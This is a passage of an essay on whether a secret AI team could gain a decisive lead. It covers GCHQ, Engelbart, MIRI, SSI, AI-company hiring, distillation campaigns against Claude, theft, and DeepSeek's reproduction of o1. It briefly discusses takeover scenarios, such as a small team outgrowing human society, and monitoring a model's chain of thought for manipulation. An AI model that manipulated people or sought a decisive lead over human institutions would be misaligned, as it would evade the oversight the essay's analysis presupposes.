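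The same problem affects Mansfield's survey and Bostrom's table of lags, but it is worst here because agencies choose what to release. GCHQ disclosed Cocks's work partly by chance. In 1997 he was due to give a talk on a newer idea, and the agency expected people to ask about his part in the early history. Without that talk, the lag might have been longer than 24 years. So the lags for public-key cryptography and differential cryptanalysis can show that secret leads of several years happen, but not how often or how long the longest ones last.

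An agency can hide a discovery, and perhaps the messages it decrypts as a result, but it could hardly hide having overpowered every rival. Any discovery that is still secret has therefore not yet given anyone a decisive lead, however many years ahead its owner may be.

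## Small teams that relied on themselves: Engelbart's laboratory, MIRI and Safe Superintelligence

GCHQ and the NSA had government money and could keep a secret for decades without selling anything. The team imagined in the 2008 debate was much smaller. Yudkowsky asked whether "a brain in a box in a basement" could suddenly outgrow human society.

Three small groups have attempted something similar. Douglas Engelbart's laboratory worked in the open but tried to get ahead by using its own tools to build better ones. Yudkowsky's institute MIRI and the company Safe Superintelligence (SSI) kept their research to themselves.

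### Engelbart's tools for making tools

In 1962 Engelbart, who worked at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including designing better computer tools. He then led a team that pursued this plan for years. In 1968 he gave the first public demonstration of the mouse to a thousand computer professionals, and also showed them email, video conferencing and linked documents like those on today's web.

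Hanson thought Engelbart had come closer to a real UberTool than anyone else he knew of. In one of the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he asked what odds people should have given Engelbart's team of taking over the world, though Engelbart never suggested that it might. The team displaced almost nobody. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Engelbart founded the Bootstrap Institute in 1989 to continue the work, and *Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing* (1997) says he ran it with his daughter. Knowledge Federation's *The Incredible History of Doug Engelbart* recalls that he answered "3.6%", half joking, when someone asked him in 2010 how much of his vision people had implemented.

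Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern tools. The demonstration would have given him any key insights he had missed, but most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If Hanson is right, a secret team has a serious problem, because its only users are its own members.

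Yudkowsky thought the tools had improved too small a part of the work. Engelbart was rightly enthusiastic about cutting and pasting text, but most of the effort of writing goes into thinking of good sentences and arguments. If he overestimated the share of effort that went into typing by a factor of ten, a tool he expected to make writers 20% more productive would make them only 2% more productive. Even eliminating typing altogether would make a writer only about 11% faster if typing is a tenth of the work.

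Both explanations fit what happened, so Engelbart's case doesn't show which is right. Hanson thinks a more successful team would need many more users, while Yudkowsky thinks it would need a tool that does the thinking itself.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that a software team depends on suppliers. Engelbart would have had to buy chips and electricity from other companies, and his private tools could not have made either better or cheaper. A team that could do everything itself would be more dangerous. Yudkowsky imagined one whose researchers were software copies of human brains, running 10,000 times as fast as people and able to have new hardware built immediately. For that team, a lead of fifty minutes would be worth about a year of research at human speed.

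### MIRI's undisclosed research

In November 2018 MIRI adopted something close to the plan that had made Yudkowsky's audience laugh in 2011. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first prominent AI research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings.

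MIRI was working on alignment, the problem of building AI that reliably does what its makers intend, and was not trying to beat other developers to a more capable system. It worried that its results might also help people build powerful AI that nobody could control.

Soares explained the worry with two comparisons. MIRI's results might be like interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that keeps track of rounding errors. Interval arithmetic doesn't make computers faster, and MIRI should publish results of that kind as widely as possible. Or the results might be like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning, which can. Publishing results of that kind might speed up dangerous AI, and it could take years to find out which kind MIRI had.

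He also expected secrecy to make the research faster, whereas Hanson would have expected a closed team to fall behind. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be unsafe to publish. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and at retreats, where everyone knew the discussion would stay private. Under the new policy, they could explore an idea first and decide later whether to publish it. They would also spend less time explaining half-finished work to outsiders who had no use for it.

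Soares also expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, outside scientists would give it less feedback, and donors would struggle to tell whether the work deserved their money. He also acknowledged that the longer MIRI held back a result, the more likely someone else was to find it independently.

The effect on hiring seems to have been modest. In 2017, MIRI aimed to add about ten researchers over the next two years. It was up two by its 2018 fundraiser and up eight by the end of 2019, with a ninth about to start. These figures can't show how many people decided not to apply. Donors also kept supporting MIRI, giving about $6.4 million in 2020, and it felt secure enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser.

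In online discussions of which AI safety organisations deserved donations, some people came close to treating MIRI's secrecy policy as a disqualification. A MIRI-funded researcher replied that it was fair to judge an organisation by its public output alone, but that one with some public output could still pass. Others said their support had always depended on whether they trusted the judgement of MIRI's leaders. Secrecy made that trust more important because outsiders could see less of MIRI's work.

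The research went badly. In 2018 none of the people involved expected it to end soon. A year later MIRI reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was flawed. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the research or moved to different experiments. MIRI repeated this verdict in a 2024 strategy update, when it was putting policy and public communication ahead of research.

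Soares did not include secrecy among the three causes he suggested, although it could have contributed to two of them. Outside critics might have found a flaw in the theory sooner, or noticed that MIRI was approaching the work in the wrong way. But the project was also extremely ambitious, and such projects often fail even without secrecy. It sought a new foundation for AI to replace gradient descent, the method of many small adjustments that companies use to train neural networks.

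MIRI is also a poor test of whether a closed team stops receiving other people's results. Most AI researchers were publishing on neural networks, which were not MIRI's main interest, so MIRI would have had limited use for their work whether or not it kept its own secret.

Isolation may even have helped. During the pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers lived and worked together in small groups in the countryside. They reported faster feedback and more changes of direction, the biggest of which was the decision to move away from this research.

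### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the company in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI planned to make a single product, a safe superintelligence (an AI more capable than people at most intellectual work), and to sell nothing before that. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports that SSI called this "scale in peace" and released no research results in its first two years.

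Investors gave SSI billions of dollars anyway. Akshita Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that SSI raised $1 billion within four months. It raised another $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia announced an investment without disclosing its size. The Economist put it at $5 billion, which would bring the total to $8 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* gives the total as $7 billion and the number of employees as just over 50, so SSI has raised roughly $150 million per employee.

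SSI's team is small, but it needs more computers than a basement could hold. Its deal with Nvidia should increase its computing power tenfold within a year. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed only after "rare access" to SSI's secret research. Nvidia also supplies SSI's rivals. Until the deal, SSI had used chips from Google, which competes with it directly and whose parent company, Alphabet, has also invested in it. There is no sign that Nvidia or Google passed anything on, but both now have some insight into a project that is supposed to be closed.

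Nvidia's decision is also one of the few outside indications that the research is good. It is weak evidence because, according to Globes, SSI will probably return the money to Nvidia by buying its processors.

SSI has lost one of its three founders. Gross left for Meta, as Globes' *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* notes, and Sutskever has said that nobody else from SSI went with him. One departure in two years is very low turnover for an AI company. But a founder presumably knows most of what the company knows, so a single departure can take much of that knowledge elsewhere even if nearly everyone else stays.

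Sutskever has said little about the research itself. In a statement quoted by The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*, he described it as focused on overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. He said more about his general views in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, when companies advanced by adding data and computing power, and that AI was now returning to an age of research. He said a basic weakness of current models is that they generalise much worse than people. When Patel asked what might fix this, Sutskever replied that he had many opinions, but that some machine-learning ideas were no longer discussed freely, probably including this one.

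SSI's original plan was to release nothing before superintelligence, but he was not fully committed to it. He still liked being shielded from market competition. But he said SSI might release something earlier if superintelligence turned out to be far off, or because it would be valuable for the world to see powerful AI at work.

Nor did he seem to expect a lasting lead. In the past, he said, when one company made an advance, others scrambled to produce something similar and then competed on price, and he expected much the same to happen again. He also thought that companies' strategies would converge as AI became more powerful, although there he was talking mostly about how to make it safe. So the head of perhaps the most secretive AI company roughly agrees with Hanson about what happens after a breakthrough. (Someone who did expect a decisive lead would have good reasons not to say so in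 an interview.)

In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, said that the company planned to release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which also has a stake in SSI, then said that he had access to a new model and that it would be the year's most important release. He did not name the model or its maker. People online guessed that it was SSI's and that it could keep learning after training by changing its own weights as it read.

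None of this has been confirmed, and investors are hardly neutral judges of a company they partly own. SSI does not appear to have released a model by early October. If the guesses are right, though, outsiders learned through leaks that SSI had something well before they learned its method. That is to be expected, since the first secret fits into a sentence.

### What outsiders can infer from silence

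None of these groups has publicly shown anything like a decisive lead, though SSI is only two years old and could still gain one. Three attempts are also too few to establish much. Even if one such team in ten would eventually get far ahead of everyone, the chance that three teams chosen at random would all fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

A secret team's silence is also hard to interpret. A team with a breakthrough would publish nothing, look for more money and buy as many chips as it could, but so might a team with a famous founder and no results. Outsiders know about the failure of MIRI's project mainly because MIRI told them. If MIRI had said nothing, they could have believed for years that the project was going well.

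SSI's silence should become more informative over time, because even patient investors will eventually want to see results. Globes reports that some of its investors are thought to be pressing the company already. If SSI still has nothing to show several years after its computing power has grown tenfold, it will be much harder to believe that it is hiding a success.

MIRI and SSI also announced their secrecy, which a team trying to hide its existence would not do. Such a team could avoid journalists and might do without famous founders, but if its research needed as much computing as SSI's, it would still have to get thousands of chips from somebody.

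## Hiring, copying and theft between AI companies since 2023

SSI can stay quiet about its work partly because it has about fifty employees and no product. Its largest competitors employ thousands of people and answer questions from millions of customers every day, so they can't avoid revealing some information. Since 2023, however, they have chosen to publish much less.

### What companies stopped publishing

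When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it described the model's size, design and training data in some detail. Its technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size and design, the hardware, the training compute, the data and the training method. OpenAI said it withheld these details because of competition and safety.

Google DeepMind tightened its rules more gradually. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had begun delaying generative AI papers it considered strategic by six months. One of its researchers told the newspaper that they could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper today. The delay is shorter than even the year or so in Mansfield's survey. DeepMind may think that a paper has lost most of its strategic value after six months, or it may fear that researchers would leave if they had to wait longer to publish.

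Companies also disclose less about their finished models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave them an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in December 2025. The researchers changed some of the questions between the two scorecards, so the averages are not strictly comparable.

Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their main models closed, so they can learn from what others release while publishing little themselves, which is something like the advantage Yudkowsky wanted for his institute in 2011. But this advantage applies only to papers and released models, and much of what the American companies know is in the heads of people who can leave.

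### Hiring

In the summer of 2025 Meta set up a laboratory to build superintelligence and recruited for it from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. These sums suggest that know-how is worth a great deal, although Meta was also paying for the recruits' future work.

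People move back as well. In January 2026 Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines, a company they had helped to found after leaving it. Among people with AI skills and one to five years' experience, a third changed jobs within a year, according to a survey cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. (The survey covers far more than the leading laboratories, where turnover may be quite different.)

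DeepMind can slow the spread of its knowledge through hiring because it is based in London, and English courts will enforce a reasonable non-compete clause. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was holding some of its British staff to such clauses for up to a year, during which it paid them. By the time a rival hears what they know, much of it can be a year old.

Californian companies can't enforce noncompete clauses, and since January 2024 the state has required them to tell employees that these clauses are void. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* describes trade-secret law as one of the few tools these employers have left.

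Trade-secret law protects particular information, such as source code or an unpublished training recipe, against people who take, reveal or use it improperly. It doesn't cover an employee's general knowledge and skill. An engineer who has spent three years training models has learned which experiments tend to fail, and no court could stop her from using that knowledge without stopping her from doing her job. Californian courts treat a ban on using such knowledge as, in effect, a non-compete agreement. For the same reason, they reject the theory, which many other places accept, that a company can sue because a former employee in a similar new job will inevitably use its secrets. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* explains that in California the company must show that somebody actually acquired, disclosed or used its secrets.

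Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025 and OpenAI a month later, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Eight people had left xAI for OpenAI at around the same time, and xAI alleged that Li and one other had taken source code and other confidential material. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 because the complaint described what the employees had done before they joined OpenAI, but nothing that OpenAI itself had done.

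xAI then narrowed its case to a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June Lin dismissed the suit again, this time for good. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she wrote that asking candidates about their past work is routine, and that a ruling for xAI could make employers liable whenever they did it. She also held that a company which merely receives a secret, without seeking it, has not acquired it in the sense the law requires. OpenAI called the suit baseless and said that it never obtained any of xAI's secrets. In July it asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal fees. Li, whom xAI is suing separately, denies wrongdoing.

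The court ruled only that xAI had not alleged enough to support a lawsuit, and did not decide whether any secret reached OpenAI. xAI had earlier won a court order that kept Li from starting at OpenAI, which then withdrew its job offer. That weakened xAI's case, because it could no longer argue that Li had used its secrets there.

Even a company with a good case may struggle to prove it. A company can find out that a competitor copied its customer list when its customers start getting calls. But outsiders can't inspect a competitor's model, and an improvement from a copied training method looks just like one the competitor found by itself. The law therefore probably deters people from taking files to a new employer more than from taking ideas.

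Apple filed a stronger complaint against OpenAI on 10 July 2026. It alleges that a former engineer downloaded dozens of Apple's confidential files while working for OpenAI, and that interviewers asked Apple employees to bring parts and prototypes. These allegations are unproven and concern hardware rather than AI models. OpenAI can also cite a 2020 case that Apple won, in which a Californian court ruled that hiring people who know a competitor's business is not theft by itself.

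### Distillation

A rival can learn from a model without meeting anyone who built it. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many tasks, keeps the good answers, and trains the student to give similar ones. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts.

Companies routinely train smaller, cheaper "student" models on the output of their own larger "teacher" models. They can use the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next word, as well as the finished text. If the teacher gives "Canberra" 95% and "Sydney" 4% as the capital of Australia, the student learns both the right answer and which wrong answer is most plausible. An outside customer usually sees only "Canberra", so a student trained on that output learns less from each example.

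Distillation transfers some of a model's abilities, but it doesn't give the student's developer the teacher's weights, code or training method to use in building its next model. The developer also needs a decent model of its own to start from, and chips to train it on. It can copy only the outputs that the teacher's customers can see. Companies now hide most of the step-by-step reasoning their models produce before answering, because a student model could learn a lot from it.

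OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI claimed in a memo to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work and had found new ways to hide that it was doing so. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) named three Chinese companies and claimed that together they had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

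| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | What Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, marking of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use |

Anthropic said that it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests, and that some details matched particular researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. Anthropic said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. If this is accurate, copying can begin within a day of a release, although the copier must still train and test its own model.

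In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had seen. On 8 September the NSA and two other American agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale". Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports that Anthropic had by then counted seven Chinese laboratories doing this. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI said it had found related activity by more than 15,000 users since July and had linked a core group of them to Moonshot.

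Moonshot had earlier denied using distillation to develop its models. Alibaba had not responded when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes the ministry's argument that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation.

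The ministry has a point about American developers. Musk testified in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. Thinking Machines reportedly used one of Moonshot's open-weight models, among others, to generate early training data. But Moonshot published those weights for others to use, which is different from opening thousands of accounts under false names.

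Some Chinese developers probably did distil American models, since several companies and agencies describe similar activity. How much it helped them is much less clear. The accusers have published totals and descriptions without the records behind them, and they have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic, for example, used its February post to argue for limits on selling advanced chips to China. The Indian Express' *Is China really stealing AI from American companies?* quotes Charles O'Neill, who leads model training at an American company that sells access to Chinese models, as saying that people exaggerate how much of these models' ability came from Anthropic. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese progress.

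The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much a company gained from distillation. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are a tiny amount of text next to the trillions of words in a large model's training data, but the late stages of training, in which a model learns to reason through problems or use tools, can work with far fewer examples. According to a White House memo quoted by ASIS International, distilled models can appear comparable on select benchmarks, which leaves open how well they do other work.

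Defences against distillation may mostly push copiers towards other companies' models. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by about 90% to 99%. Unnamed sources then claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot had switched to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose defences they considered looser. Nobody has confirmed the switch. If it happened, a company can't protect its lead this way unless its nearest competitors protect their models too, because copiers can distil the next-best model instead.

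### Theft

The best-documented theft of an AI company's secrets was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with copying confidential files to a personal account while he secretly worked with technology companies in China. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

He began copying files in 2022, and Google did not discover this until around the end of 2023. The files ran to thousands of pages and mostly described the chips on which Google trains and runs its models, and the software connecting them. They were closer to plans for the equipment that produces a model than to a model itself. A rival would still have needed to make the chips or have them made. The verdict didn't depend on whether anyone had built anything from the files.

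In 2023, OpenAI also lost internal details of its AI development to an intruder, but the public did not learn of the theft until July 2024. In both cases the victim or the public found out more than a year late, so known thefts may be a poor guide to how much was stolen in the past year.

Weights can spread much faster. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes how other developers then built a family of models on LLaMA. But Meta had already given the weights to many outsiders, so the episode is weak evidence about weights that a company keeps on its own machines.

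### What each route carries, and how fast

| Route | What it carries | How soon | What the rival still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | an idea, sometimes a full method | at once, after any delay the company imposes | practice in making it work |
| Hiring | know-how and ideas | as soon as the person starts work; up to a year later from DeepMind | code, data and machines |
| Distillation | some of a released model's abilities | copying can start within a day of release; training takes longer | the method, and anything unreleased |
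| Theft of documents | designs and methods | whenever the thief delivers them, perhaps long before anyone notices | practice, and often equipment |
| Theft of weights | everything the model can do | once the thief has the file and enough chips | the skill to build its successor |

A company can learn more by combining several kinds of leak than it would from each separately. A newly hired researcher may know why a method works but lack the examples needed to train a model with it. Distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, provides those examples without explaining the method. Published papers help with both. A team that wants to keep its lead must therefore do more than stop the worst leak.

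### Should the laboratories lock down?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that American AI companies were protecting the most important secrets in the world about as well as an ordinary start-up would. He expected them to leak the key breakthroughs behind artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) to China within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security.

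He distinguishes weights from algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that give better AI for the same training compute. He thinks weights will matter most once models are extremely capable, particularly if a model could automate AI research, but that the secrets needed protection immediately because companies were already discovering the methods for those future models. Thousands of people had access to these secrets, and some talked about them at parties.

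He estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Over a few years, he argues, secret methods could be as valuable to the United States as having 10 or 100 times as much computing power. If every method leaks after a year, the leader is only one year of methods ahead, which is an advantage of about three times. A tenfold advantage takes about two years of secrecy and a hundredfold advantage about four, even if rivals find nothing themselves. (He also expects some gains beyond this trend, which would shorten these times.) His larger figures therefore depend on companies keeping secrets considerably longer than Mansfield's firms did.

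He believes AI companies can keep their secrets, because only dozens of people need to know the details of any one breakthrough. He gives the example of trading firms, which keep their secrets even though several people told him they could destroy their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour. Hanson might have found this example awkward in 2011, when he was debating at a trading firm. But many trading firms rely on non-competes, which AI companies in California can't use.

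A company will struggle to keep everyone who knows a secret, even if only a few dozen people do. If 30 people know it and a third of them change jobs each year, the first will leave after about a month on average. If only a tenth leave each year, it will take about four months. Most of those who leave will not join a rival, and some who do will keep quiet, but the chance that someone has passed on the secret grows with each departure.

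*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues the opposite, that talent and ideas will spread whatever companies do. It points out that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and that people often move between organisations and countries. It also cites a public ranking in which users compare two models' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI.

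This doesn't refute Aschenbrenner. He predicted that China would keep up if companies didn't protect their secrets, and most of them had not done what he asked. The ranking also compares only released models, and it doesn't show whether the Chinese companies caught up through leaks, distillation, published papers or their own discoveries. Security could slow leaks and distillation but not the other two.

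People also disagree about how much security would slow research. Aschenbrenner accepts that it might do so by 10%, and thinks a country is better off keeping 90% of its progress than having rivals steal all of it. He considers this a problem for the government because no company wants to slow down alone. If rivals advance only through leaks, secrets need to last just 11% longer to make up for a 10% slowdown. However, *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that security strong enough to resist a state would slow research a lot. If it halved the speed, secrets would have to last twice as long just to keep the same lead, and rivals who make their own discoveries would gain on the leader in the meantime.

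Aschenbrenner thinks the slowdown is worth it because he expects a short lead to matter far more than it used to. In the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition with a 20- or 30-year lead in weapons defeated Iraq's army, one of the world's largest, in a 100-hour ground war. Situational Awareness claims that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because superintelligent machines would compress decades of military research into a few years. If so, a decisive lead would shrink from the 30 years in Kokotajlo's examples to a length that a company or country might hold. Aschenbrenner also wants the lead for safety, because a country could pause for six months without losing a two-year lead, but not a two-month one.

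His plan also addresses the objection about talent. It includes security clearances, constant monitoring, strict separation between teams and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". He doubts that private companies could do this alone, and wants the government to help. So he agrees with his critics that an ordinary company can't stop people from taking what they know to a competitor. His laboratories would be more like Los Alamos, where Fuchs leaked the design even though officials read the mail.

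## How soon rivals matched OpenAI's reasoning models, and what company secrets are worth

A few months after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, an OpenAI release provided a fairly good test of how long a company can keep a valuable training method to itself. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 model that was far better at mathematics and programming than its earlier models. OpenAI showed what the model could do but kept the training method secret. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar scores, and published an account of how R1 was trained.

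### What OpenAI revealed

o1 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes the training only in outline. The company had used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The announcement doesn't say what the tasks were, how OpenAI rewarded the model or how much computing the training took.

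OpenAI also hid the chain of thought and showed users a summary instead. Its stated reasons were competitive advantage, user experience, and the hope of monitoring the model's unedited reasoning, for example for signs that it was manipulating someone.

Even so, competitors learned on the first day that reinforcement learning could produce much better reasoning. On AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, o1 got 74% of the answers right on its first try, against 9% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o. They also learned from two graphs that accuracy kept rising as OpenAI trained the model for longer, and as the model spent longer on each problem.

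Much of the remaining knowledge had already been published. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison saw o1 as an extension of a familiar trick, asking a model to "think step by step", which a paper had described in May 2022. Early in 2024, DeepSeek's researchers published the reinforcement learning algorithm they would later use for R1. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI's secret was mainly that known ideas would work very well together at a large scale, plus the details of how to do it.

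### How DeepSeek trained R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe two models. The first, R1-Zero, is the simpler one and the more informative about the method.

They started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model trained only to predict the text of web pages and e-books. They then gave it problems whose answers a computer can check. For mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one. For programming, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. DeepSeek's collection for R1 had about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily check them.

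For each question the model writes 16 answers. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, with a separate reward for laying the answer out properly. The algorithm then compares each answer's reward, *r*, with those of the whole group:

*A* = (*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes the model more likely to write answers like those with a positive *A* and less likely to write ones like those with a negative *A*. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an *A* of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore works only if the model can already solve some of the problems some of the time.

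Nobody showed R1-Zero how to reason, but as training continued, its answers became longer, and it more often checked its work and tried a different approach. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then had the resulting model write about 600,000 worked solutions, keeping only correct ones, and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing. It finished with another round of reinforcement learning. These stages made R1 much better at following instructions, but added only about two points to the AIME score.

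| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| MATH, easier competition problems | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces, programming-contest rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,029 |

R1 was clearly better than o1-preview at mathematics and programming and slightly worse at science. It was roughly level with the full o1. The table shows o1's scores from September, before OpenAI released it. Small differences mean little, because each company tested its own models, possibly in different ways.

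The catch-up time was therefore a little over four months, counting from OpenAI's first release. It was longer counting from the discovery, because OpenAI must have had the method working for a while before it announced anything. The discovery date matters more for a secret lead. A team that never released its model would not have given DeepSeek the hint.

DeepSeek had also matched OpenAI's method without catching up with the company. OpenAI had announced o3, its next reasoning model, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out, but did not release it until April 2025.

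Once two companies know a secret, either one can make it public. DeepSeek published R1's weights and method, so OpenAI's other competitors could use them too.

### Did DeepSeek use OpenAI's outputs?

OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, most formally in the 2026 memo to Congress. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek write that the base model's training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books and included no text that DeepSeek had generated by machine. They say they did not deliberately include answers written by OpenAI's models, but they found many on some of the web pages and accept that the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

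DeepSeek says that for the later stages of training it used text from its own models, which human annotators partly rewrote and checked. Outsiders can't verify this because the company released the weights without the training data.

DeepSeek could not have collected o1's full chain of thought just by asking it questions, because OpenAI hid that reasoning from customers. This makes one version of the accusation less likely. DeepSeek could still have collected final answers and summaries, or the outputs of older OpenAI models, and these could have improved its base model. A better base model would help because reinforcement learning can only strengthen good solutions that the model already finds sometimes. DeepSeek makes a similar point when it says that its base model's training data contained a lot of worked reasoning.

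So some of OpenAI's progress probably reached DeepSeek, at least through the public web. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether it also copied from OpenAI deliberately, or how much worse R1 would have been without what it got from OpenAI. Better security could not have prevented the accidental leak through the web, because OpenAI would have had to stop its customers from posting what its models wrote. A secret team with no customers would not leak its progress this way.

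### What 809 models suggest about company secrets

R1 is one reproduction of one method. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked more generally how much of the difference between a better language model and a worse one comes from computing power, from methods that everybody has, and from something only the better model's developer has.

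They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, after correcting the scores for lucky guesses. They estimated each model's training compute, *c*, as 6 × the number of parameters (its weights) × the amount of text it learned from. They then fitted this equation:

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ *c* + δ + ν + ε

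The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the model answers correctly, where *y* is its score. A model that scores 80% has odds of 4 to 1. β₀ is a constant, and β₁ measures how much additional compute helps. The term δ is the same for every model released in the same period, so it captures methods that spread through the whole field. The term ν is the same for every model from one developer, so it captures whatever that developer does consistently better or worse than others. The term ε is whatever is left over.

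They estimated β₁ at 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. This would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

This also lets them express better methods as an equivalent amount of compute. The period effect between the first and last of their three periods was 0.69, and 10 to the power of 0.69/0.79 is about 7.5, so shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 helped as much as about 7.5 times the compute. That is roughly in line with Aschenbrenner's estimate that methods improve threefold each year, although his figure also includes secret methods.

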